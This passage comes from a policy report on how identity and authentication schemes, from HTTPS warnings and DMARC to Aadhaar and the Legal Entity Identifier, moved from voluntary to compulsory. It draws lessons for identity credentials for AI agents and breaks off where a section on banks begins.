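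Google could hardly have done this in 2015, when someone who opened 100 pages would have seen 55 to 70 warnings and would soon have changed browsers or learned to click through without reading. With 95–99% of pages on HTTPS, the same person would see one to five. Chrome reduces the number further by not repeating the warning for sites the user visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. As in the blocking model for agents, punishing those who refuse became less disruptive as their number fell.

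Some sites that appeared to refuse HTTPS couldn't adopt it. Many home routers and office printers have a settings page at an address such as 192.168.0.1. Millions of networks use that same address, so a certificate authority has no single owner to issue a certificate to. On Linux, only 84% of page loads used HTTPS, but the figure is nearly 97% without private addresses like these. Chrome's new default exempts these addresses. It also lets users click past the warning or turn it off, so an HTTP site remains on the web, though it may lose many first-time visitors.

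The spread of HTTPS must have removed many opportunities for attack, because it prevents eavesdropping and tampering on the connections it covers. But Thompson and colleagues don't count actual attacks, so they don't show whether harm fell, and they point out that an attacker needs only one unprotected page load. HTTPS also does nothing about dishonest websites, because a fake shop can get a free certificate as easily as a real one. In 2023 Google dropped the padlock icon from Chrome's address bar, partly because people took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy. People could also mistake an agent's signature for a sign that the agent is trustworthy.

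Sites that have complied must also keep up with new conditions. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting widely used ECDSA P-256 certificate authority keys from 15 March 2027. A site whose certificate depends on such a key must replace the certificate, even if it has not expired, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Google has security reasons for the change, but the change also shows how much control a browser maker has over a system it does not own.

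### Email: the largest inboxes set the rules

The sender of an email can put any address in the "From" line, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Engineers developed three techniques to detect this:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the domain's owner publishes the public key. Web Bot Auth applies much the same idea to web requests.
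- With DMARC, the owner publishes a policy that tells receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. The options are to deliver them as usual (`p=none`), treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

All three were available by 2012, but many senders didn't use them because the benefit went largely to recipients. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to use DMARC and other safeguards from February 2024, according to dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* (2024). Google counts anyone who sends around 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts as a bulk sender, according to Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses. *4 best practices for bulk email senders* (Fleck, 2024) reported that Microsoft had announced plans to join them, and Microsoft's rules for Outlook took effect in May 2025.

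No law required email authentication, but a shop or newspaper that can't reach Gmail users loses a large part of its audience. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains newly set up authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024. It also cites Google figures showing that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. If the two Google figures describe the same traffic, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived that year.

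Many senders did only what they had to. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* cites data from the second quarter of 2025 in which 63% of senders with a DMARC policy had set it to `p=none`. This setting satisfies Google and Yahoo and lets owners collect reports of forgeries, but owners who use it aren't asking anyone to block the forgeries. Agent operators could likewise do the minimum under a signing rule, for example by signing only the site's name and leaving out the optional parts that make a signature harder to misuse.

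Gmail stepped up its temporary and permanent rejections of mail that broke its rules from November 2025, according to a Google notice quoted by DMARCguard. The rules had not changed. They also require a one-click unsubscribe link and a spam rate below 0.3%, so authentication doesn't guarantee delivery.

The 5,000-message threshold exempts most small senders from the strictest rules, but a club with no technical staff that emails a monthly newsletter to 6,000 Gmail users may still have to follow them. In a Mailgun survey, 36.9% of senders were not familiar with the new requirements. Many of them probably send too little mail to be affected, but others may learn about the requirements only when their messages bounce.

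The evidence on fraud is weaker than the evidence on adoption. AutoSPF reports a 35% drop in phishing over the holiday season, but it sells email authentication, and a change between two seasons can have many causes. Authentication makes it harder to forge a bank's exact address, but a fraudster can still register a domain that looks like the bank's, set up all three techniques correctly and send fraudulent email that passes authentication.

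### Chip cards: a change in who pays for fraud

The data on a payment card's magnetic stripe stays the same, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copied code useless. Chips were common in Europe well before American shops could read them. Visa began the American transition to chips in 2011, according to its *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019).

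The card networks still allowed the magnetic stripe, but they changed who paid for counterfeit fraud. Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. From then on, the shop bore it if the real card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it.

Suppose a terminal costs a shop $300 and the shop sees $200 of counterfeit fraud a year. Under the old rule, the bank bore that loss, so the terminal would have saved the shop nothing. Under the new rule, the terminal pays for itself in a year and a half. A café with only $10 of such fraud a year would need thirty years to recover the cost, and could reasonably keep its old terminal. In the terms used earlier, this is a choice with a penalty, and the penalty is largest for the shops with the most fraud.

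The number of American merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 to more than 3.5 million by 2019, according to PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments. About a quarter of storefronts still did not accept them, almost four years after the deadline. The number of Visa chip cards rose from about 160 million in September 2015 to over 521 million in June 2019, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*. By then, 99% of Visa's American payment volume was on chip cards, according to Visa (2019).

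Fuel stations had the most trouble, because replacing the card readers in petrol pumps is slow and expensive. The networks moved the stations' deadline from October 2017 to October 2020, and later to April 2021. Station owners had to ask private companies for more time, as they might have asked a legislature to delay a law.

Visa reports that counterfeit fraud fell by 80% at shops with chip terminals. This is the best result on harm among these systems, but Visa has a stake in the change, and its figure leaves out shops without chip terminals, where counterfeiters could still go. The chip also doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen card number into a website. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), economists who studied the shift for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses afterwards. They expected that share to fall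 as more merchants installed terminals.

Card networks could use the same method for agents by making shops pay for disputed purchases made by unsigned agents. Shops would then have a reason to require signatures even if unsigned agents had never caused them trouble.

### Caller ID: a law that reached only part of the network

Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone when they call. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards, lets the caller's phone company sign the call so that the recipient's company can check it. Each signature has a grade of A, B or C. An A means the signing company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

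The standards were ready by early 2018, and that November the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, urged companies to adopt them voluntarily. Congress found progress too slow and made the technology mandatory in the TRACED Act of 2019. Large carriers had to comply by the end of June 2021, and most smaller ones later. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026) notes that by May 2026 companies had been deploying it for about five years.

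TNS, which sells services to phone companies, reports that 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers (TNS, 2026). The smaller carriers' share had fallen by nearly 25% in 2024 (TNS, 2025). Many small carriers still use older, non-internet equipment that drops the signature, and they often can't afford to replace it quickly.

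A call may pass through several companies, and one old link is enough to lose the signature. If a call crossed three links and each preserved the signature 75% of the time, only 0.75³, or about 42%, of signed calls would arrive with it intact. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 41.7% of all calls arrived signed (30.1% with an A, 3.3% with a B and 8.3% with a C), though some of the rest had never been signed. An honest caller who uses a small carrier may therefore look the same as someone hiding a false number.

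Robocalls, which play a recorded message to large numbers of people, have not clearly declined. ScamVerify, a company that checks suspicious calls, puts the number at 29 billion in 2025, a four-year high. This is a vendor's figure, and nobody knows how many calls there would have been without signatures. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of phone companies, also shows a mostly flat level of signed robocalls.

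Robocalls can be signed because a signature verifies only the number, not the purpose of the call. A robocaller can rent real numbers from a careless phone company, which then signs the calls.

The FCC responded in May 2026 by proposing stricter oversight of signing and tougher rules on how well companies must know the businesses whose calls they carry. One of its stated goals is to cut companies that enable robocalls out of the phone network. The duty is thus growing from signing calls to being responsible for customers. Governments that required agent IDs might go through the same steps if fraudsters turned out to have valid IDs too.

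### Android: identity checks for app makers

The four systems so far provide little evidence about private individuals. Google's verification of Android developers is closer to an agent ID because it ties software to the person or company responsible for it.

Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, a practice known as sideloading. On 25 August 2025, Google vice president Frey announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (2025) that all apps would have to come from verified developers. Frey argued that criminals hide behind anonymity and return with a new app as soon as Google removes the last one. Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than in apps available through its store. This figure shows that sideloading is riskier, but it doesn't measure how much malware mandatory registration would eliminate.

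The rule applies to certified Android devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, says these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). A developer who objects to the rule therefore has almost no other Android devices to offer apps on outside China.

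#### The protests

By February 2026, 41 organisations, including the Free Software Foundation, the Tor Project and Proton, had signed an open letter to Google. Nextcloud (2026), a German software company that also signed, published the letter in full. The signatories objected to having to pay Google a fee, accept its terms and upload government identification to distribute apps outside its store.

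The letter lists who might be left out. Volunteers on open-source projects may not want the paperwork, and people in countries under sanctions may be unable to register. Activists who make tools for evading censorship might be in danger if a government obtained their names. Humanitarian groups may need to release an app within hours. The signatories also argued that Google had shown no evidence that Android's existing protections, such as malware scanning and warnings before sideloading, were inadequate.

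Some critics also saw a commercial motive. The EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that Google was fighting a court order that would stop it from punishing developers who use rival stores, and said registration could give Google a new way to keep its monopoly. F-Droid called the rule an existential threat, according to the campaign site Keep Android Open.

#### The concessions

Google kept the rule but loosened it. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the company promised in November 2025 to let experienced users install unverified apps. It launched this "advanced flow" in August 2026. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes the steps. The user enables a setting in the phone's developer options, unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone, wait 24 hours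 and return to the setting to allow unverified apps for a week or indefinitely.

The one-day wait is meant for scams in which the caller stays on the phone and talks the victim through an installation. It gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone. People who install apps from a computer with Android's developer tools don't have to wait (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). In a poll on Android Authority, which published that article, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are more likely than most people to sideload apps, so the poll reflects committed users' views rather than the public's.

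Google also created free accounts for students and hobbyists, which require no government identification. These accounts let a developer share apps with up to 50 devices, up from an original limit of 20.

Keep Android Open dismisses the advanced flow as a deterrent that almost nobody will complete. A user who waits a day can install unregistered apps indefinitely, so the site overstates the restriction when it says Google will block them with no way to opt out. Its better argument is that Google controls the exception. The flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android, so Google could tighten or remove the flow at any time.

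#### The state of the rule in late 2026

Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven stores. It will extend to the rest of the world from January 2027, and to every source of apps over several months, according to Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Developers have registered millions of apps since March, and Google says these apps account for over 99% of installs.

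That percentage measures installs, not apps. A few popular apps account for a large share of installs, so thousands of small ones could be missing without changing it much. It also doesn't measure whether developers were happy to register, since Google had already announced the deadline. It is too early to tell whether the rule reduces malware. Criminals can try to register with stolen identities or pay someone else to register, and the result will depend on how well Google catches them.

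Most users can still install unverified apps if they change a hidden setting and wait a day. Verification may already be compulsory in practice for a small developer whose audience won't do that.

### DNSSEC and Do Not Track: little reason to comply

DNSSEC is an old, well-supported security standard that is still optional. It protects the domain name system, which translates a name such as airline.example into an IP address. An attacker who forges the translation can send visitors to the wrong server. With DNSSEC, the domain's owner signs the translation so that software can detect a forgery. The current version dates from 2005, and the top level of the system has used it since 2010, but only around one in twenty .com domains use it.

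The owner of a domain gains little from signing it with DNSSEC. If an attacker diverts visitors to a false site, HTTPS will usually expose it because it has no valid certificate for the name. A mistake in signing can also make a site unreachable, as happened to Slack, a workplace chat service, in September 2021. Nobody with power over website owners has penalised them for refusing to sign. Major browsers don't warn about unsigned domains, which work just as well as signed ones.

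Small incentives have increased the use of DNSSEC where someone offered them. The organisation that runs the Dutch .nl domain gave discounts for signed names, and more than half of .nl domains are now signed. In 2008, the US government ordered its own agencies to sign their domains. DNSSEC is rare in most other parts of the internet.

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent every website a request not to track the user. Major browsers began to offer it in 2011. It was trivial to use, but it worked only if websites honoured the request. They had to give up advertising income to do so and lost nothing by ignoring it.

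In 2012 Microsoft turned on the Do Not Track setting by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertising companies objected that the setting no longer reflected the user's choice, and many refused to honour it. The group writing the standard closed in January 2019 without industry agreement. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because trackers could use it to help tell people apart.

Global Privacy Control is a browser signal that differs little from Do Not Track technically, but California requires companies covered by its privacy law to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to do so. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer such a signal.

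### Web Environment Integrity: withdrawn after protest

In 2023 Google engineers proposed a way for websites to check their visitors' devices and software. A site would ask the browser for a statement, signed by a third party such as the maker of the operating system, that the device and its software were genuine. The site could then decide how to treat visitors without one.

The proposal shared several aims with agent IDs. According to 9to5Google, sites could have used it to detect non-human traffic in advertising, bulk account creation and password guessing. Critics compared it to DRM, the technology film and music companies use to control what people do with their files. They feared that sites would shut out people who used ad blockers, unusual browsers or less common operating systems. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also opposed it.

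On 2 November 2023 Google's engineers withdrew the proposal, and Google (2023) confirmed that the Chrome team was no longer considering it. The proposal lacked consent from the public and from other browser makers. If Chrome had offered the check, many sites would probably have used it, which would have made it possible to penalise refusal.

Google still planned a narrower version of its device check for media players embedded in Android apps. The market share of the company behind an ID scheme can matter as much as the scheme's design. Apple had already introduced a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens, with much less controversy, and Claburn (2023), in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API*, suggests that Apple's version was less worrying because fewer people use Safari than Chrome.

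Google dropped its proposal for the web in 2023 but kept the one for Android in 2026, although both drew fierce protest. One likely reason is that Google alone decides which Android devices it certifies, while the web has several browser makers who expect to be consulted. The web proposal was also at an early stage, so Google lost little by dropping it. On Android, Google had stated a specific harm and could offer exceptions that left most users unaffected.

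### The eight systems compared

The years in the table run from when people could first use a system until refusing it first put them at a general disadvantage. For Android, the count starts at the system's announcement, and for chip cards, at the start of the American transition.

| System | Route | Years taken | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Browser warnings and free certificates | About 23, to the 2018 label, and 8 more to the full warning | Chrome warns new visitors before they reach the site |
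| Email authentication | Rules set by the largest inbox providers | About 12 | Gmail may reject a bulk sender's mail |
| Chip cards in the US | Card networks shifted liability | About 4 | The shop pays for counterfeit fraud |
| Caller ID signatures | Law, after slow voluntary use | About 3 | The carrier breaks federal rules |
| Android verification | Decision by the platform's owner | About 1, in the first four countries | Users must change a setting and wait a day |
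| DNSSEC | Voluntary, with local incentives | Not generally required after 21 | Almost none |
| Do Not Track | Voluntary promise by websites | Abandoned after about 8 | None |
| Web Environment Integrity | Proposal by a browser maker | Withdrawn within months | None, since it never launched |

The fastest changes came from parties that could set a deadline and penalize those who missed it without needing anyone else's agreement. However, speed did not predict results. Caller ID signatures became legally required within about three years, but robocalls continued. The switch to chip cards took slightly longer, and counterfeit fraud fell sharply at shops with the new terminals. A chip makes a counterfeit card useless, whereas a call signature only identifies a phone company that may not care what its customers do. Agent IDs are more like call signatures than chips, because an agent with a valid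 ID can still commit fraud.

### How agents differ

Websites that don't use HTTPS and emails without valid signatures are much easier to detect than unsigned AI agents. Chrome can detect with certainty whether a page arrived over HTTP, and Gmail can check whether a message has a valid signature. Chrome could therefore strengthen its warnings in stages without ever mistaking an HTTPS site for an HTTP one. Services that put similar pressure on unsigned agents will also turn away some people they mistake for agents.

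A few browser makers set the HTTPS requirements for millions of websites, but the websites themselves check agents and can set different requirements. The closest equivalents to Chrome are the card networks and the companies that filter web traffic.

The systems also differ in whose identity they reveal. An HTTPS certificate identifies a server and an email signature identifies a sending domain, so a traveller can read an airline's website or newsletter without the certificate or signature revealing anything about the traveller. A chip confirms a card that the shop would have seen anyway. This may help explain why these systems spread with little public resistance, while Android's requirement for government identification met considerable opposition.

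An agent's ID could belong to either group, depending on whether it names only a large operator or identifies an individual user. People who run their own agents at home are both operator and user, so even an ID that names only the operator would identify them.

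## Identity numbers for people and companies

A state can make an ID compulsory without ordering everyone to get one, as the history of Aadhaar, India's identity number, shows. Aadhaar was voluntary at first, but governments then required it for one purpose after another. India's Supreme Court reversed some of those requirements but not others.

### How Aadhaar became a requirement

In January 2009 India launched the authority that runs Aadhaar, its identity number system. The authority records a person's name, address, photograph, fingerprints and irises, and issues a twelve-digit number. A ration shop can then scan a customer's finger and check with the authority that the print matches the number. Supporters hoped to help poor people who had no other identity papers and to remove fictitious recipients from welfare lists. By October 2024 about 1.38 billion people had a number.

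Some public bodies soon began to demand an Aadhaar number. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the scheme in 2012, and in September 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking a number. In August 2015 it limited the use of Aadhaar to food rations and cooking fuel, which halted a plan to link the number to voter registration. Two months later it allowed a few more schemes, including pensions, as long as participation stayed voluntary. These orders made Aadhaar legally voluntary, but a pensioner whose local office ignored them could do little except go to court, so the number was probably already compulsory in practice for some people.

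The Aadhaar Act of March 2016 then let governments require the number for benefits paid from central funds. In 2017, the government extended the requirement to income tax, bank accounts and mobile phones, all within months. Aadhaar had gone from voluntary to mandatory in about eight years.

On 26 September 2018 four of five judges upheld the scheme but narrowed it:

| Use | Before the judgment | After the judgment |
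|---|---|---|
| Benefits from central funds | Required by law | Required by law, though a failed fingerprint check should not cost anyone a benefit |
| Income tax | Required by law | Required by law |
| Bank accounts | Required by law | Customers may use another ID |
| Mobile phones | Required by government order | Customers may use another ID |
| School admissions | Some schools insisted on it | Schools may not insist |

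The majority accepted that preventing theft from welfare schemes justified some intrusion on privacy, but not that the government could demand biometric data from every bank customer to catch a few money launderers. The dissenting judge would have struck down the whole Act, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of parliament cannot block.

The judgment shows that a scheme can become less compulsory, but it did not end private use of Aadhaar. A 2019 law let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as one option among several, and new rules in January 2025 opened it to more private services. Some people also wanted to use Aadhaar. When election officials revised Bihar's voter list in 2025, the Supreme Court told them to let people missing from the list use Aadhaar to challenge the omission.

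### Cooking gas at two prices

The newest large requirement is harder to classify as voluntary or mandatory. Since 1 October 2026, households have had to pass a biometric Aadhaar check to buy cooking gas at the subsidised price, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). Those who refuse can still buy gas at the market price, but they lose a subsidy of about 210 rupees on a standard 14.2-kg cylinder and receive 5-kg or 10-kg cylinders instead, depending on local availability.

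A household that uses eight standard cylinders a year would lose 1,680 rupees, or about $18. A middle-class family could choose to accept that loss, but the rule may be compulsory in practice for a family that would have to go back to cooking on firewood without the subsidy. Biometric Update's headline, *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (2026), is therefore right about some households and too strong for others.

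Almost 90% of customers had passed the check by 19 September, leaving between 28 and 31 million who had not. The estimate is a range because IANS reports the official figure of 274.3 million as the number of verified customers, while Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) reports it as the number of all customers. Some of the unverified connections may be fraudulent or duplicates, which the rule is meant to remove, and others may belong to customers who have not yet done the check.

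The number also keeps gaining new uses. *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in October the Delhi government required proof of Aadhaar for its electricity subsidy, to establish recipients' identities and target the money better. A month later it announced Aadhaar authentication for a citizen data platform, according to *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Using one number across many schemes makes it easier to combine a person's records.

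Some schemes that require an identity number also accept other documents. A national scholarship for children now requires Aadhaar, but officials must accept other documents from a child who has no number or fails the check, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). These alternatives matter more where the number is hard to get. Verma (2026) reports in *Why Assam Has Restricted Aadhaar Enrolment For People Above 18 Years?* that the state of Assam restricted new enrolment for adults in June 2026, with exemptions for some communities until March 2027.

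### Fingerprints in Jharkhand's ration shops

The best evidence on what such checks do comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where shops sell subsidised grain to ration-card holders. The state began requiring a fingerprint check in 2016. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on the change, covering 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the check early in 87 randomly chosen subdistricts and later in the other 45. The researchers surveyed households about the grain they received and compared the answers with official records of what the state had sent. The gap is called leakage, and most of it is theft.

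On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage. Shopkeepers in Jharkhand usually stole by giving real customers less grain than they recorded, and rarely by inventing customers. The check confirmed who came to the shop, but not how much grain they took home. It also hurt the roughly 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. The value of their rations fell by about a tenth on average.

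In July 2017 the state began using the scanners' records to decide how much grain to send. If the records showed that a shop should have had 500 kg left over, the state sent 500 kg less. Leakage then fell sharply. But some shopkeepers had already sold the leftover grain on the side, and they passed part of the cut on to their customers. Between a fifth and a third of the reduction in grain came out of households' rations. The state made this change everywhere at about the same time, so the evidence for its effects is weaker than for those of the fingerprint check.

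The state was also cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to ghost beneficiaries. According to The Wire, close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households, so counting every deletion as a prevented fraud would greatly overstate the fraud prevented. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

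The same three economists had found much better results in another state. *Building State Capacity* (2016) reports their experiment with biometric smartcards for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, which covered 157 subdistricts and 19 million people. The cards predated the use of Aadhaar there but worked on a similar principle. Payments became faster and more predictable, less money leaked, and people did not lose access to the programmes as a result. The time workers saved was worth about as much as the whole system cost.

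Unlike Jharkhand, Andhra Pradesh went on paying people who had no smartcard. This made the new system less effective against fraud but protected people it failed to reach. Jharkhand's officials treated a missing link as grounds for cutting someone off. In a later review of both studies, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards first among their policy suggestions. The government's case for biometric checks is reasonable where fraud depends on false identities, as it may with duplicate gas connections. But the savings look larger than they are if nobody checks who dropped out.

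### The Social Security number as identifier and password

The United States introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to record workers' earnings for their pensions. For decades the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. Federal agencies nonetheless began using the number for other records in the 1940s, and the tax authority adopted it in the 1960s. Banks, landlords and phone companies followed. Nobody had to plan this function creep, because each new user found it convenient that almost everyone already had a number.

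Many companies made a further mistake by treating anyone who knew the number as its owner. The number was useful as an identifier because many parties could know it, but that also made it a poor password. In 2017 hackers stole the numbers of more than 140 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau. Most victims still have the same number, because the government replaces it only in limited circumstances.

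API keys are used for both identification and authentication, much as Social Security numbers are, whereas signed requests keep the two functions separate. An operator can replace a stolen API key, which is harder with a Social Security number and impossible with a fingerprint.

### The Legal Entity Identifier: no code, no trade

Companies also have an identity number, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). This 20-character code points to a public record of an organisation's name, address and owners. Regulators wanted it after struggling in the 2008 financial crisis to work out which firms had claims on the failed bank Lehman Brothers. The G20 endorsed the system in 2012, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, oversees it.

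Few companies rushed to get an LEI until EU trading rules required it. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, explained that from 3 January 2018 investment firms had to identify any client that was a legal entity by its LEI when they reported a trade. Trading venues also needed an LEI for each issuer of the securities they listed. Under this rule, which brokers summed up as "no LEI, no trade", a company without an LEI could still do business but could not trade shares or bonds through an EU firm.

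| Period | New LEIs per month |
|---|---|
| 2016, average | 5,600 |
| October 2017 | 105,525 |
| November 2017 | 118,195 |
| December 2017 | 163,059 |
| January to March 2018, average | about 55,800 |

The 2016 figure comes from ESMA, as reported by Markets Media, and the late 2017 figures come from GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018). The timing strongly suggests that the EU rules caused the growth, and GLEIF attributed it mainly to them. Many clients still missed the deadline. ESMA gave firms six months to trade for clients without an LEI, provided they first collected the documents needed to apply for one. It refused to extend this period beyond 2 July 2018, according to its *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018).

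Voluntary use has spread much more slowly. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, concluded in its *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) that adoption had been most successful where regulators required the code. Its *Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2024) listed cost and a lack of perceived incentives among the obstacles in cross-border payments. GLEIF says it charged LEI issuers $17 for each code issued or renewed in 2018. Companies pay the issuers more than that. The cost is modest for a bank, but a small exporter that never trades securities gets little in return.

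A legal requirement also doesn't ensure that companies keep their records up to date. Companies are supposed to confirm their details every year, but *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026), by GLEIF's chief executive, reports a renewal rate of only 57.1% in the second quarter of 2026. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs, calculated that 38% of operating entities' codes had lapsed by April 2026. The share was 15% in India, where the central bank ties the LEI to companies' continuing banking obligations, and 97% in China. The EU's trading rules contribute to the problem because an investment firm must renew its own LEI but only has to check that a client's code exists and belongs to that client.

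A lapsed LEI still identifies the same company, as GLEIF's then chief executive insisted in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs*. But the company may have moved, merged or changed owners since anyone last checked the record.

### Tying agents to a company's LEI

An LEI is public, so anyone can copy it. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a digitally signed version that lets a company prove the code is its own. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a discussion paper, proposes extending it to AI agents through a chain of credentials:

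1. GLEIF authorizes an organisation to issue vLEIs.
2. That organisation gives a company a credential containing its LEI.
3. A further credential identifies an officer of the company, such as its finance chief.
4. The officer gives an agent a mandate, which states what it may do, up to what amount, with whom and until when.

The first three steps already exist, and the fourth is proposed. Suppose a finance chief lets an agent convert up to 50,000 euros at a time into dollars until the end of the month. The agent sends its payment provider an order for 40,000 euros with the chain of credentials. The provider checks each one, confirms that the company hasn't withdrawn the mandate, and compares the amount with the limit. It would refuse an order for 60,000 euros. This is the kind of delegation credential South and colleagues described, except that the authority comes from a named officer of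 a registered company rather than a private user.

The paper sensibly suggests that, for now, such a credential may only need to show who controls the agent and what it may do. Agreeing on a permanent identity for an agent could take years, since its parts keep changing. But GLEIF leaves open whether an agent should be able to pass its mandate on to another agent. It also leaves payment providers without a standard way to receive and check the chain. And a provider that reuses the results of earlier checks to save time may accept a mandate that the company withdrew a few minutes before.

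Other proposals build on the same chain. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026) describes a way to bind agents to LEIs and vLEIs. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which carries no endorsement. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) points to Agent-Anchor, a prototype that lets a customer check during a phone call whether a voice agent belongs to the company it names. This could help against fraudsters who pose as someone's bank. GLEIF has a financial interest in these proposals because it earns a fee on every LEI.

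The vLEI suits banks and large companies better than it suits the open web, because a volunteer who runs an agent at home has no company to register. Lapsed LEIs would also matter more. If payment providers refused agents whose operator had a lapsed LEI, a forgotten renewal could stop all of a company's agents at once, but accepting those agents would leave some providers relying on old records.

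### China's network ID

China's network ID for people is newer than Aadhaar, and its use is voluntary under the rules. The police ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies issued those rules in May 2025, and they took effect on 15 July. A person submits an identity document and a face scan through a government app and receives a code of letters and digits and a digital certificate. A website that needs to verify the person can get confirmation from the state system instead of collecting a name and identity number.

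The official purpose of China's network ID is to protect personal data. Chinese law already required many online services to verify their users' real identities, so dozens of companies might hold the same person's details, and any of them could leak them. Under the rules, a platform that accepts the network ID generally may not also ask its holder for those details. People who prefer another form of verification should receive the same service.

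Critics worried more about the state than about the companies. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the 2024 draft to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity, in a Weibo post that soon disappeared. A central system could record which sites people log in to, even if each site learned less about them. Critics also expected the ID to become voluntary in name only once enough platforms and government offices had adopted it.

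Registration numbers are weak evidence of whether the ID is becoming compulsory. Around 6 million people had registered by May 2025, in a country with more than a billion internet users, but that was during a trial. Even a much higher number would not prove compulsion, since some people may prefer the ID to sending a passport photo to every app. It would be much better evidence if platforms dropped the other ways to verify a user. People can already choose only between forms of identification, because they cannot lawfully use these services without any.

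### From people and companies to agents

Governments in India did not have to threaten people who refused to enrol in Aadhaar, the national identity number, because they tied it to benefits and services, and most families need at least one of them. The pressure that made Aadhaar compulsory would also work on AI agents. A government or card network could require agent IDs for payments and for nothing else. China has gone further and plans identity codes for the agents themselves.

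An airline that verifies an agent's operator still doesn't know whether the agent bought the ticket the traveller wanted, just as a fingerprint taken by a shopkeeper in Jharkhand did not show how much grain a family received. Agent IDs could also go out of date, as some LEI records have. A service can use an ID to find the operator only if somebody keeps the operator's details current, and companies do this more reliably when a lapse has consequences for them.

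The legal protections are much harder to apply to agents. The Supreme Court weighed Aadhaar against residents' privacy and dignity, but regulators don't need to show that an agent has either before regulating it. Being shut out also does less harm. An operator can often fix a faulty key within minutes and resend the request, but a family that misses a month's rations has to find food some other way.

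This distinction does not hold when refusing an agent in effect refuses a person. Suppose someone who can't use a keyboard has an agent apply for the gas subsidy, and the website rejects the application because the agent's operator let its registration lapse. That person's household loses the same 210 rupees per cylinder as a household whose fingerprints the scanner can't read, and it needs the same remedy, which is another way to prove who is applying.

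## What websites, banks and payment networks ask of agents

In autumn 2026 several large websites and American banks turned AI agents away. Many of them objected to not knowing whose agents these were, but also to what the agents would do or to the income they would lose, so an ID would often have made no difference.

The Verge reported on 17 October that websites were blocking AI agents, according to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Users of Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the start-up Instinct had run into blocks on well-known sites, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Some services refused all outside agents, some admitted agents from companies they had a deal with, and some blocked agents by accident. Users said that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with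 their agents, but outsiders can't always tell whether a block is deliberate.

### Banks

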